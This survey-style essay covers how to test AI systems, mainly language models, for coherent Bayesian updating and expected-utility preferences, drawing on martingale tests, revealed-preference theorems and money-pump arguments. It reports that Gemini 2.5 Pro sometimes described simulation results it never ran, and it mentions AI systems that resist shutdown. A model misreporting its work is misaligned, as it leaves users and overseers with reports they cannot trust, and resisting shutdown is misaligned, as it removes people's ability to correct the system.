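For a Bayesian system, the current prediction and the average future prediction are the same. Reason and colleagues call a system action coherent if its choice stays the same when the average future prediction replaces the current one throughout the calculation. The system in the table is not action coherent, because its choice changes. The choice would have stayed the same if the gap between the two predictions had been equal for both options.

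Their experiments show that the effect can be large. In one, a simple statistical model that approximated Bayesian updating chose 100 data points to learn from. When it measured uncertainty from its current prediction, it learned less from its chosen points than from randomly chosen ones. When it used the average future prediction instead, its loss was within 0.008 of the loss with exact Bayesian choices. (The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, so lower is better.) The model was the same both times, so the difference came entirely from the formula for choosing data.

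Another experiment compared eight approximate models, mostly neural networks, in 1,000 simulated environments. The two formulas chose different data in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. Models with higher incoherence ratios tended to distort the formula's scores more, with an average rank correlation of 0.73. But the ratio did not predict how much worse the outcome was when the decision changed, which depended on the model's accuracy.

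A system can also predict accurately without updating consistently. TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables, had the lowest loss on seven of eight real datasets. On all five classification datasets, its incoherence ratio was at least ten times that of a generally less accurate Bayesian approximation. A verifier therefore cannot infer consistency from accuracy, or the reverse. Reason and colleagues did not test language models, so their results show what can go wrong when a system chooses its own data, but not how often this happens in a chatbot or an AI agent.

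### Drift in language models

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests the martingale property in models that learn from examples in the prompt. The paper's example is a drug company that is halfway through a 100-patient trial and asks a model to fill in the missing results. The order of the patients is irrelevant by design, so the prediction for a patient should not depend on whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first. If it does, the company could get different answers from the same data.

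In their simplest experiment, they showed a model the results of 50 coin flips and let it generate more. If the model is Bayesian, its probability of heads on a later flip, averaged over the flips it might generate in between, should equal its probability of heads on the next flip. They compared the drift in this average with the range that sampling error alone would produce in a Bayesian model.

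When the models generated 25 flips, most stayed within that range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 flips, partly because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 steps, and 63% in 100. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short sequences, to avoid rejecting a model that was approximately Bayesian.

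In other tasks, models still produced violations on short sequences. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a test with written records of symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues also found that uncertainty shrank too slowly with more data in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. They concluded that learning from examples in the prompt is not Bayesian, but the newest models they tested date from 2023 and the tasks were artificial.

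Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had a model answer the same question repeatedly, with all its previous answers in view. The model's own answers contain no new information about the world, so its probabilities should not change on average. Because each question had only a few possible answers, Kim and colleagues could read the exact probabilities from the model instead of estimating them from samples.

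In the example with Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model a few of its own answers to the question from separate sessions reduced the drift. So did fine-tuning the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones, although low drift is weaker evidence once developers have trained the model to reduce it.

The model's probabilities did not reliably improve when drift fell. On a set of common-sense questions, showing the model five earlier answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 78%, which only matched its accuracy when asked once normally. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right, rose from 0.127 to 0.197. Adding fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.067, below the 0.107 from asking once. Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale property is necessary for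 Bayesian inference but does not guarantee good calibration.

### Comparing updates with the exact answer

If the verifier specifies the prior (the credences before any evidence) and the probability of each observation under each hypothesis, Bayes' rule gives a single correct answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) does this with a synthetic task called ProteinWorld. A model has to identify one of eight fictional proteins by choosing up to six experiments and updating its probabilities after each. The names and numbers are new, so the model cannot have memorised the answers.

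They also used the game of 20 Questions, with 40 animals as targets. They asked the model how likely each answer was for each animal, then used its replies to calculate what its probabilities should be. This tests whether the model's updates are consistent with its own judgements about animals, even if those judgements are wrong.

Five open models updated badly in both tasks when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. By the end, the probability they gave to the right answer was on average at least 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian agent. Reasoning helped the three models that supported it. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, they came close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent's performance. In 20 Questions, Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

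A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula, so Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to run a simulation. It recognised this, but when it couldn't run code it sometimes reported results of simulations it had never run. With a Python tool, it wrote a working simulation and closely matched the Bayesian agent.

These results show that recent models can calculate Bayesian updates when given the necessary numbers. The results are weaker evidence about everyday use, where a model has to supply the prior and the likelihoods itself. Filbry and colleagues also found that probabilities stated in separate conversations were often incoherent. For almost every model and probability rule, more than half of the test cases allowed a Dutch book. When the probabilities were stated in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A system that works over many sessions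 may therefore need to store its probabilities explicitly, as Filbry and colleagues recommend.

Reasoning also changes how models weigh evidence that arrives in sequence. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models one letter per turn and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. Every letter should count equally, but when the models answered without reasoning, their answers depended too much on the last few letters. With reasoning, the weights became nearly equal. The task is counting rather than Bayesian updating, but a model that overweights recent evidence would also update incorrectly whenever the order of the data should not matter. A verifier should therefore test a model in the mode people will use.

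### Training models to imitate a Bayesian

Developers can also train a model to update its beliefs better. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that language models did not apply Bayes' rule correctly, then fine-tuned models on the predictions of a Bayesian model. Andrews describes the improvement as dramatic and reports that it carried over to new tasks.

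Better performance on new tasks suggests that the models learned something more general than a list of answers, but it does not show that they now update their own credences by conditionalisation. A model that imitates a Bayesian teacher may also learn the teacher's prior and its assumptions about the data, which could be wrong in other settings.

### Unseen histories and the choice of prior

Each martingale test concerns one history, one prediction and one kind of new data. Reason and colleagues stress that passing one test implies nothing about the others. Twenty yes-or-no observations can produce more than a million histories, and a model could update correctly after most of them but overreact after a long run of identical results. Testing a random sample of histories would probably miss such a rare failure.

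A proof can cover every history if the program is simple enough. The three-city weather program, for example, would conditionalise if it updated its table by setting the probability of each combination that the evidence rules out to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. A language model has no such table, so this proof would not apply to it.

Even a proof that a system updates as a Bayesian would not show that its prior is a good one. Suppose two systems see a coin land heads eight times in ten flips. One began with every bias equally likely, and conditionalisation gives it a credence of 0.75 in heads on the next flip. The other began with the beliefs the first would have held after seeing only 100 heads and 100 tails, and its credence is now about 0.51. Both update perfectly, so no test of their updating can show which is the better forecaster.

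More data can make the choice of prior matter less. After 8,000 heads in 10,000 flips, the two credences would be about 0.80 and 0.79. Falck and colleagues argue from this that, with enough data, a clear departure from one Bayesian model is a departure from all reasonable ones. But if a system starts with a credence of zero in the truth, conditionalising on more data can never raise that credence. When data are scarce, as with a rare disease, the verifier has to judge the prior separately.

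## Can expected-utility maximisation be tested from a finite set of choices?

A finite set of choices can prove that a system does not maximise expected utility, but not that it always does, since the next choice might conflict with the earlier ones. However, economists have found conditions that determine exactly whether some utility function could explain the choices a tester has already observed.

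### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent ranks gambles by expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The gambles have stated probabilities, so the axioms concern the agent's preferences and not its beliefs.

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
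- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when both gambles otherwise lead to the same third option.

As noted earlier, no finite set of answers can violate continuity. A test that makes the system pick an option reveals little about completeness, because every answer counts as a preference. That leaves transitivity and independence as the axioms to test.

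Three choices can reveal a violation of transitivity, and two can reveal a violation of independence. Suppose a system chooses €3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of €4,000, then chooses a 20% chance of €4,000 over a 25% chance of €3,000. Each gamble in the second pair is a one-in-four chance of getting the matching option from the first pair, so independence requires the same preference in both pairs.

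If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). The second implies that 0.25 × u(3,000) is less than 0.2 × u(4,000), so u(3,000) is less than 0.8 × u(4,000). No utility function fits both choices. Philosophers and economists dispute whether this pattern is irrational, but a system with these preferences is not maximising expected utility.

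The system could still be indifferent between the options, in which case any answers would fit expected-utility maximisation. A tester can rule this out by adding €1 to the option the system rejected and asking again.

### Afriat's theorem

Choices from budgets offer another way to deal with indifference. If more is always better, a system that buys one bundle of goods when it could have bought another with money to spare must strictly prefer the bundle it bought.

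The economist Sydney Afriat built a theorem on this idea in 1967. One bundle is revealed preferred to another if the system bought the first when the second cost no more. The relation also carries along chains, so if A is revealed preferred to B and B to C, then A is revealed preferred to C. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, the system never bought B when A was strictly cheaper. Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. (A concave function is one in which each extra unit adds no more utility than the last.)

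Suppose a system has €10 to spend on two goods. When the prices are €1 and €2, it buys 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second. When the prices are €2 and €1, it buys 4 of the first and 2 of the second. Both times, the other bundle would have cost only €8. The first purchase therefore shows a strict preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2), and the second shows the reverse, so the choices violate GARP.

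The theorem also gives an algebraic version of the test. A utility function exists if and only if each purchase t can have a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra euro, such that for every pair of purchases

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s at the prices of purchase t − amount spent on purchase t).

In the example, these inequalities require u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

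Checking GARP takes little computation. A standard method for following the chains takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of purchases, or about a million for 100 purchases. Any system that fails GARP cannot be maximising expected utility. But GARP is weaker than expected-utility consistency, because a system can pass GARP with a utility function that does not take the expected-utility form.

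### Measuring a violation

Most studies measure violations of GARP with Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index. To calculate it, a tester shrinks every budget to a fraction e of its size when deciding which other bundles the system could have afforded. The index is the largest e at which the purchases satisfy GARP. In the example, each budget shrinks to €8 at e = 0.8. Neither rejected bundle costs less than that, so the violation disappears. The violation remains at any higher e, so the index is 0.8. Andrews notes that a computer can find the index by binary search, checking GARP once at each step.

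Researchers often take an index of 0.8 to mean that the system wasted 20% of its income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that this is a mistake, because a system wastes money only if it has a goal it could have reached for less, and no utility function fits the choices. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024), by Matthew Polisson and John Quah, defends a more careful reading, in which the index is the efficiency of the system's least efficient purchase, under the utility function that makes this figure as high as possible.

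Under some utility function, the first purchase in the example is optimal and about €2 of the €10 spent on the second is wasted, which is about 10% of total spending.

The index can also mislead when used to compare systems. Echenique describes two consumers who each switch between the same two sets of preferences. One uses the second set in one period out of ten, and the other alternates between the two each period. Both have an index of 0.8, although the first is much more consistent. In another of his examples, making the two sets of preferences more different raises the index. The index also has no principled threshold for passing. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", because it is familiar from statistics.

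The index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a bundle in the cycle costs exactly as much as the budget. Andrews proves that testers can avoid this by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, provided the system spends its whole budget and treats each choice separately.

Money-pump indices measure how much a trader could gain from the inconsistency. In the example, a trader could buy (4, 2) for €8 at the first prices and sell it to the system for €10 at the second prices. The trader could also buy (2, 4) for €8 at the second prices and sell it to the system for €10 at the first prices, making a total profit of €4 on sales of €20, or 20%.

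These indices are positive exactly when GARP fails, and their values have a clear monetary meaning. They can also distinguish between cases with the same cost-efficiency index. In a two-purchase example from Echenique, the cost-efficiency index is again 0.8, but the trader's profit would be 35%. He warns that money-pump indices can also fail to track how unstable a system's preferences are, and recommends reporting several measures together.

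### Statistical power

Passing GARP means little if almost any choices would have passed. Suppose a system has €20 to spend in one round and €10 in the next, at the same prices. If it spends its whole budget each time, it cannot violate GARP, because in the second round it cannot afford the bundle it bought in the first.

Even a test with crossing budgets may rarely detect an inconsistent system. Suppose a system picks a random point on each of the two budget lines from the worked example. There is a one-in-three chance that its first bundle would have been affordable in the second round, and a one-in-three chance that its second bundle would have been affordable in the first. The system violates GARP only if both are true, so it passes eight times out of nine. If the tester asks about each budget ten times, the random chooser fails about 97% of the time.

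Testers often use random choosers to estimate a test's power, its chance of detecting a violation. The method goes back to a 1987 paper by the economist Stephen Bronars. Echenique shows that it can miss important differences between tests. In one example, a consumer spends 98% of its money on the second of three goods in the first round and 98% on the third in the next. The cost-efficiency index is about 0.2 with one pair of price lists, but the same consumer passes with another pair that differs only in which good is cheap in the second round. A random chooser would do equally well on both tests. Testers therefore also need to simulate the kinds of inconsistency that a real system might have.

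Power matters when interpreting the best-known GARP result for a language model. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average cost-efficiency index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than that of human subjects in similar experiments. Andrews accepts that the tests had enough power for the study's purposes, but notes that they used only two goods and fairly few budgets. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) adds that the result was highly sensitive to changes in the prompt. The result is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

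### Testing beliefs and utility together

GARP tests only choices and a coherence check tests only credences, so a system could pass both and still ignore its credences when it acts. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a condition that tests beliefs and choices together. It holds exactly when one set of credences and one increasing, concave utility function explain every choice in a finite set.

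The choices are purchases of tickets that pay out in different states of the world. Suppose that a rain ticket pays €10 if it rains tomorrow and a dry ticket pays €10 if it does not. A system makes these purchases:

| Round | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Tickets bought | Payoff if it rains | Payoff if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €6 | €3 | 3 rain, 2 dry | €30 | €20 |
| 2 | €5 | €5 | 2 rain, 5 dry | €20 | €50 |

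The purchases satisfy GARP. In the first round the system spent €24, and the second bundle would have cost €27, so the first purchase does not reveal a preference for the first bundle over the second.

But no combination of credences and a concave utility function can explain both purchases. Let r and d be the system's credences in rain and no rain, and let u′(x) be the extra utility of one more euro when the payoff is x. A system maximising expected utility buys tickets until the last euro spent on each kind adds the same expected utility. In round 1, rain tickets cost twice as much, so r × u′(30) must equal 2d × u′(20). In round 2, the prices are equal, so r × u′(20) must equal d × u′(50).

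Because the utility function is concave, an extra euro is worth at least as much at a payoff of €20 as at €30 or €50. Round 1 therefore implies that r × u′(20) is at least 2d × u′(50), which contradicts round 2. The system bought more rain tickets when they were relatively more expensive, and changing its credences cannot explain this.

The general condition cancels everything the tester cannot observe. The tester lists pairs of payoffs, with the larger payoff first in each pair. Across the list, each state and each round must appear first as often as it appears second. For each pair, the tester divides the ticket price for the larger payoff by the price for the smaller one. For every such list, the product of these ratios must be at most 1. Balancing the states cancels the credences, and balancing the rounds cancels the differences in budgets. In the example, the pairs are €30 and €20 if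 it rains, and €50 and €20 if it does not. The product is (6 ÷ 5) × (5 ÷ 3) = 2, so the condition fails.

A linear program can do the search, so a tester does not have to try every possible list. Andrews's version has one variable for each ordered pair of payoffs. With 50 rounds and four states, that is 39,800 variables, which a laptop can handle. He also proposes an index based on a looser test, which counts a pair only if the larger payoff, multiplied by e, still exceeds the smaller one. The index is the largest e at which the condition holds, which is two thirds in the example.

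The condition applies only to payoffs in money, and it assumes that the system never seeks risk and values money equally in every state. A failure may therefore mean that one of these assumptions is wrong. Economists have developed related tests for other assumptions. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) applies increasingly strict tests to the same data, from GARP to expected utility, and uses a version of the cost-efficiency index for each. Its expected-utility test treats every state as equally likely, which makes it stricter about beliefs than Echenique and Saito's condition.

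### Systems that answer at random

All these theorems treat each choice as a definite preference, but a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so a cycle of three choices could be due to chance. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) therefore tests two conditions on the probabilities of each choice.

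Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a system picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. The other condition, the mixture model, allows the system to draw a new ranking at random for each choice, as long as every ranking is transitive.

A system can fail weak stochastic transitivity even if every ranking it uses is transitive. Suppose it is equally likely to use the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. It then picks A over B two thirds of the time and B over C two thirds of the time, but A over C only one third of the time. A tester has to decide in advance whether such a system should pass.

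Song and colleagues asked ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 to choose between gambles, and collected 60,000 answers. Only 11 of 600 statistical comparisons gave substantial evidence of a violation, and all 11 involved versions that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or instructions. Each answer was limited to a single token (a word or part of a word), so the study does not show how the models would choose after reasoning.

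### Axiom tests on recent models

Reasoning before answering seems to make models' choices more consistent. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Models that reasoned first satisfied the axioms more often, regardless of family or size. A finite set of choices cannot refute the continuity axiom, so a continuity score must measure a stronger condition than the axiom.

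Tak and colleagues conclude that using models without reasoning in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded". This may be too strong. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by an expected return and a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not write out any reasoning first. Their choices were still almost perfectly transitive, and they consistently rejected investments that were worse in both respects. Models may not need to reason to be consistent when the options are this simple.

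The same models did worse when Buchanan and Foster changed details that should not matter. Moving an option within the list, or adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model preferred an option. These changes usually left the order of preference the same and altered the choice only when two options were nearly equal, so a test that uses only clear-cut choices would miss the problem.

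### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. They reported that the preferences of more capable models fitted a utility function better, and took this as evidence that coherent values emerge as models improve. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. However, the paper reports a gap between these utilities and how the models behaved.

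Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the idea more stringently. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three better and three worse variations of each, making a seven-step ladder. They kept the 100 ladders whose order was clear and compared every step with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version of an outcome less often than a worse one.

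On average, only 59.5% of the resulting seven-step curves never fell. When comparing two steps of the same ladder directly, however, the models chose the better one about 97% of the time. The models could therefore order the steps, but their choices between a step and other outcomes often contradicted that order. The table shows the share of curves that never fell for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning.

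| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both modes, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, scored 60.0%. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models much more consistent, but it made GLM-4.5 less consistent.

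The two sets of results are less contradictory than they seem. Each curve has six steps up, and one small dip is enough to fail it. If a model went the wrong way on 8% of the steps, independently, only about 61% of its curves would never fall. A fitted utility function could still predict most of that model's choices. Whether such a model counts as coherent depends on how many errors the standard allows.

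Ajayi and colleagues' test also has a problem with statistical power, because flat curves pass. A model that always rejects the ladder's outcomes would get a perfect score. This may have raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6, whose curves were notably flat. With reasoning, it scored highest of any model but had the smallest share of curves with a statistically clear trend.

### Do choices follow from stated beliefs?

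A system's choices may fit some utility function but not the credences it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin and others, 2026) develops a test for this mismatch. Suppose a model states a 30% risk of disease for each of 100 patients but recommends treatment for only half of them. If the patients it chooses to treat turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model must have used information that its stated credences left out. The study found this pattern in medical decisions. A verifier who checks only stated credences may therefore miss some of what determines the system's choices.

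Other evidence is more favourable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models how likely they were to succeed at tasks and had them decide on contracts for the work. Their decisions were approximately rational given those estimates. But the researchers fitted a utility function to each model's choices, which makes a good match easier to find.

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) removed this freedom by telling the models the loss from each kind of mistake. In one case, a model decides whether to offer a student extra support. Unnecessary support carries a loss of 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out carries a loss of 1,000. Offering support has the lower expected loss if the probability of dropping out is above 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. A model that states a probability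 of 30% and offers no support is therefore choosing the option with the higher expected loss by its own estimate.

They tested six small models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The models often acted against their stated credences, and also changed those credences when the costs appeared, even though the evidence about the student was the same. Fine-tuning substantially reduced these errors, including on subjects and wordings absent from the training data. This shows that small models can learn to apply costs they are given, but not that they have consistent utilities of their own. Yamin and colleagues describe the most capable models as imperfect but fairly coherent on such tests.

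Andrews reported in August 2026 that tests of language models against Echenique and Saito's condition, or related conditions, "appear not to exist". None seems to have appeared by early October. The closest study is Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), which tests whether a single hidden credence can explain many kinds of answer. They gave models 500 cases each on kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions, including direct requests for a probability, practical decisions and bets at stated odds. They then estimated the model's credence from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

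The predictions were good for the most capable models. Given two cases, Smolin and Wilder's method usually ranked them correctly, with scores between 0.8 and 0.95 (0.5 would be chance). Weaker models were much less predictable. But the main analysis allows random errors and fits a separate decision threshold for each kind of choice, so it does not require one utility function to explain every choice. A model could do well on it and still violate Echenique and Saito's condition. A researcher could easily test that condition directly by asking a model to divide 50 budgets among four kinds of ticket, then running the linear program on the answers.

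## Must a rational system maximise expected utility?

A failed check proves that a system's choices do not maximise expected utility, but not that the system is doing anything wrong. Philosophers who consider the failure a fault usually point to money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the system, that leaves it where it began but poorer. Critics reply that a system can violate some of the axioms of expected utility theory without losing anything this way.

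### Cyclic preferences

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example from 1955. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because one step in rank is worth more to them than $500. But they prefer the assistant to the full professorship, because it pays so much more. The dean can exploit this cycle:

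1. The candidate pays $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant professorship.
2. They pay $20 to swap the assistant for the associate professorship.
3. They pay $20 to swap the associate for the full professorship.

The candidate now has the original offer and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

This version fails if the candidate knows all three offers in advance. They can see that accepting the second will lead them to accept the third, which returns them to the full professorship with less money. They prefer the assistant professorship both to that outcome and to their original job, so they accept the first offer and refuse the second.

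Gustafsson answers with a different set of offers, which the dean also announces in advance. The candidate again starts with the full professorship.

| Offer | If the candidate accepts | If the candidate declines | What the candidate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full professorship, less $20 | Offer 2 | Accepts, because declining would lead to the associate professorship |
| 2 | Associate professorship | Offer 3 | Accepts, because declining would lead to the assistant professorship |
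| 3 | Assistant professorship | Full professorship | Accepts, because they prefer it |

This time, the candidate loses money because of foresight. Reasoning backwards from the third offer leads the candidate to pay $20 immediately, when declining all three offers would have kept the full professorship for free.

### The other axioms

Gustafsson makes similar arguments for the other axioms of expected utility. The argument for independence applies to the system that chose €3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of €4,000, but chose a 20% chance of €4,000 over a 25% chance of €3,000.

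This system holds a ticket with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where it has an 80% chance of winning €4,000. Its overall chance of winning is 20%. A trader announces that if the ticket reaches the second stage, the system can swap it for €3,000. The system knows it would accept, so its ticket now amounts to a 25% chance of €3,000. It prefers the original ticket, so it pays the trader €1 now to cancel the later offer. It could have kept the original ticket for free by declining the swap when offered.

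Gustafsson finds only what he calls "almost" a money-pump argument for the continuity axiom. A person who would never accept any risk of death to get a second candy bar violates this axiom. A trader could charge such a person a fixed fee for removing an arbitrarily small risk, but the person does get something in return.

Some of the arguments also assume other axioms. The argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and the argument for the version of independence that expected-utility theory needs assumes both completeness and transitivity. The argument for continuity assumes the other three axioms. Without completeness, Gustafsson's money pumps still work against cyclic preferences and against direct violations of independence like the one above, but these are not enough to establish expected-utility theory.

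### Sticking to a plan

The candidate could also avoid the loss by deciding at the start to decline every offer and keeping to that plan. Gustafsson considers several versions of this reply and rejects them all. If the candidate still prefers the assistant professorship when the third offer comes, declining it goes against their own preference. If they change their preferences to fit the plan, their preferences are no longer cyclic, which is the change the argument was meant to support. And if they value keeping to the plan for its own sake, they care about a past decision that has no bearing on what they can still get.

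A blog post from March 2026, *On The Independence Axiom*, defends planning. It relies on a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond, which shows that independence follows if an agent carries out its plans and chooses at each point by looking only at what is still possible. An agent can keep the first condition and drop the second. In the ticket example, it would plan to refuse the €3,000 and then refuse it, even though it would have taken the money if it had faced the same choice without any history.

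The ticket example contradicts the post's further claim that agents who predict their own future choices are immune to money pumps. The system pays the €1 because it predicts what it will do later.

Gustafsson's objections to planning concern what is rational, and do not show that a system that reliably keeps to its plans would lose money. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) concludes that an agent should satisfy the axioms if it is going to decide on each offer separately. An agent that chooses its responses to all the offers together, as a package, cannot be exploited, but doing this over time takes self-control that the agent may lack. An AI agent that handles each offer in a new session, with no record of its plan, would have to decide on each one separately.

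### The argument about advanced AI

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this kind of reasoning to advanced AI in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one example, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. She ends up with one orange and five apples, so she has lost three apples. Her trades don't fit any fixed exchange rate, since she gave four apples for each orange she acquired but received only two and three apples for the oranges she gave up.

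Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because another available strategy would have given Alice more of something she wants and no less of anything else. He claims that any agent whose behaviour does not fit expected utility is using a dominated strategy somewhere. If people cannot see a powerful AI wasting resources like this, he argues, it will look to them like an expected-utility maximiser. He accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, and that his examples are not proofs.

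Critics object that none of the theorems people cite for the general claim proves it.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | Any link to losses |
| Savage's theorem | A similar result that also derives probabilities from preferences | Any link to losses |
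| Dutch book theorems | Incoherent credences allow guaranteed losses | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | Undominated strategies maximise expected utility for some probability distribution | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which it assumes |

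Some defenders reply that every theorem has assumptions, and that a short summary can leave some out. For example, it is easy to prove that if a system names a price for every possible swap and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences contain no cycles. But this result assumes complete preferences, because a system that can price every swap already has them. The two sides largely agree on the mathematics, and the open question is whether an advanced system's preferences would be complete.

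Another defence relies on training. Developers who notice a system wasting resources will try to correct it, so a heavily optimised system should have few such faults left. This is a reasonable prediction, but it covers only the losses that training penalises.

### Incomplete preferences

An AI system that helps a charity choose between funding a clinic and funding a school might prefer neither. If it were indifferent between them, adding €100 to the clinic's budget would make it prefer the clinic. If it still has no preference after the addition, it has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

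A gap in its preferences seems to make the system exploitable. Suppose it starts with the clinic, and someone offers to swap the clinic for the school, and then to swap the school for the clinic with €100 less. The system has no preference against either swap, but if it accepts both, it ends up with the clinic it started with, minus €100.

The system can avoid this by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. It turned down the fully funded clinic in the first swap, so it refuses the poorer clinic and keeps the school. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never preferred the poorer clinic to the school.

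The rule works more generally for a system that knows its future offers and whose strict preferences are transitive. Such a system gives up an option only if the next stage contains something no worse. Suppose the system gave up option A, and the rule now forbids option B because B is worse than A. The rule would force the system to act against its preferences only if the remaining option, C, were worse than B. But then B and C would both be worse than A, so the system would not have given up A.

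Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump, which he designed for cautious agents with incomplete preferences. The system starts with the clinic and knows it will receive these offers until it accepts one:

1. Keep the clinic, with €100 less.
2. Keep the clinic, with €200 less.
3. Take the school.
4. Take the school, with €100 less.

A system that declines all four offers keeps the clinic with its full budget. In Gustafsson's analysis, a system that reaches the fourth offer might accept it, so a cautious system would take the school at the third. It would therefore be choosing at the second offer between the clinic with €200 less and the school, and it might choose either. To avoid the risk of losing €200, it accepts the first offer and loses €100.

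The rule also defeats this pump. A system that has declined the school will not accept the school with €100 less, and one that has declined to lose €100 will not accept losing €200. The system can therefore safely decline the first offer, and it ends up with either the school or the clinic and its full budget.

Gustafsson would object that the rule makes the system consider options it can no longer have, which is like honouring a sunk cost. But people usually criticise attention to sunk costs because it leads to worse choices, such as finishing a bad film because the ticket was expensive. The rule may conflict with Gustafsson's conception of rationality, but it only settles choices where the system has no preference, so it doesn't make the system worse off by its own preferences.

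A verifier could easily mistake such a system for a faulty one. The system might choose the clinic over the school on Monday, then on Tuesday choose the school over the clinic plus €100. If these are separate decisions, the system has lost nothing, but a check that treats every choice as evidence of complete preferences would still record a violation.

According to the blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments*, some partial proposals for the shutdown problem (how to build AI systems that do not resist being switched off) use agents with incomplete preferences. A verifier who required expected-utility maximisation would reject these designs.

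### What counts as an outcome?

If the verifier describes outcomes in enough detail, any behaviour counts as maximising expected utility. Whatever a system does, someone can write a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history of the world that results and 0 to every other. The verifier therefore can't predict what a system will do next just from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

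A traveller pays $50 for each of three taxi rides, from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. The trip wasted $150 if an outcome is just the city where the traveller ends up, but if an outcome is the whole journey, the traveller may enjoy round trips.

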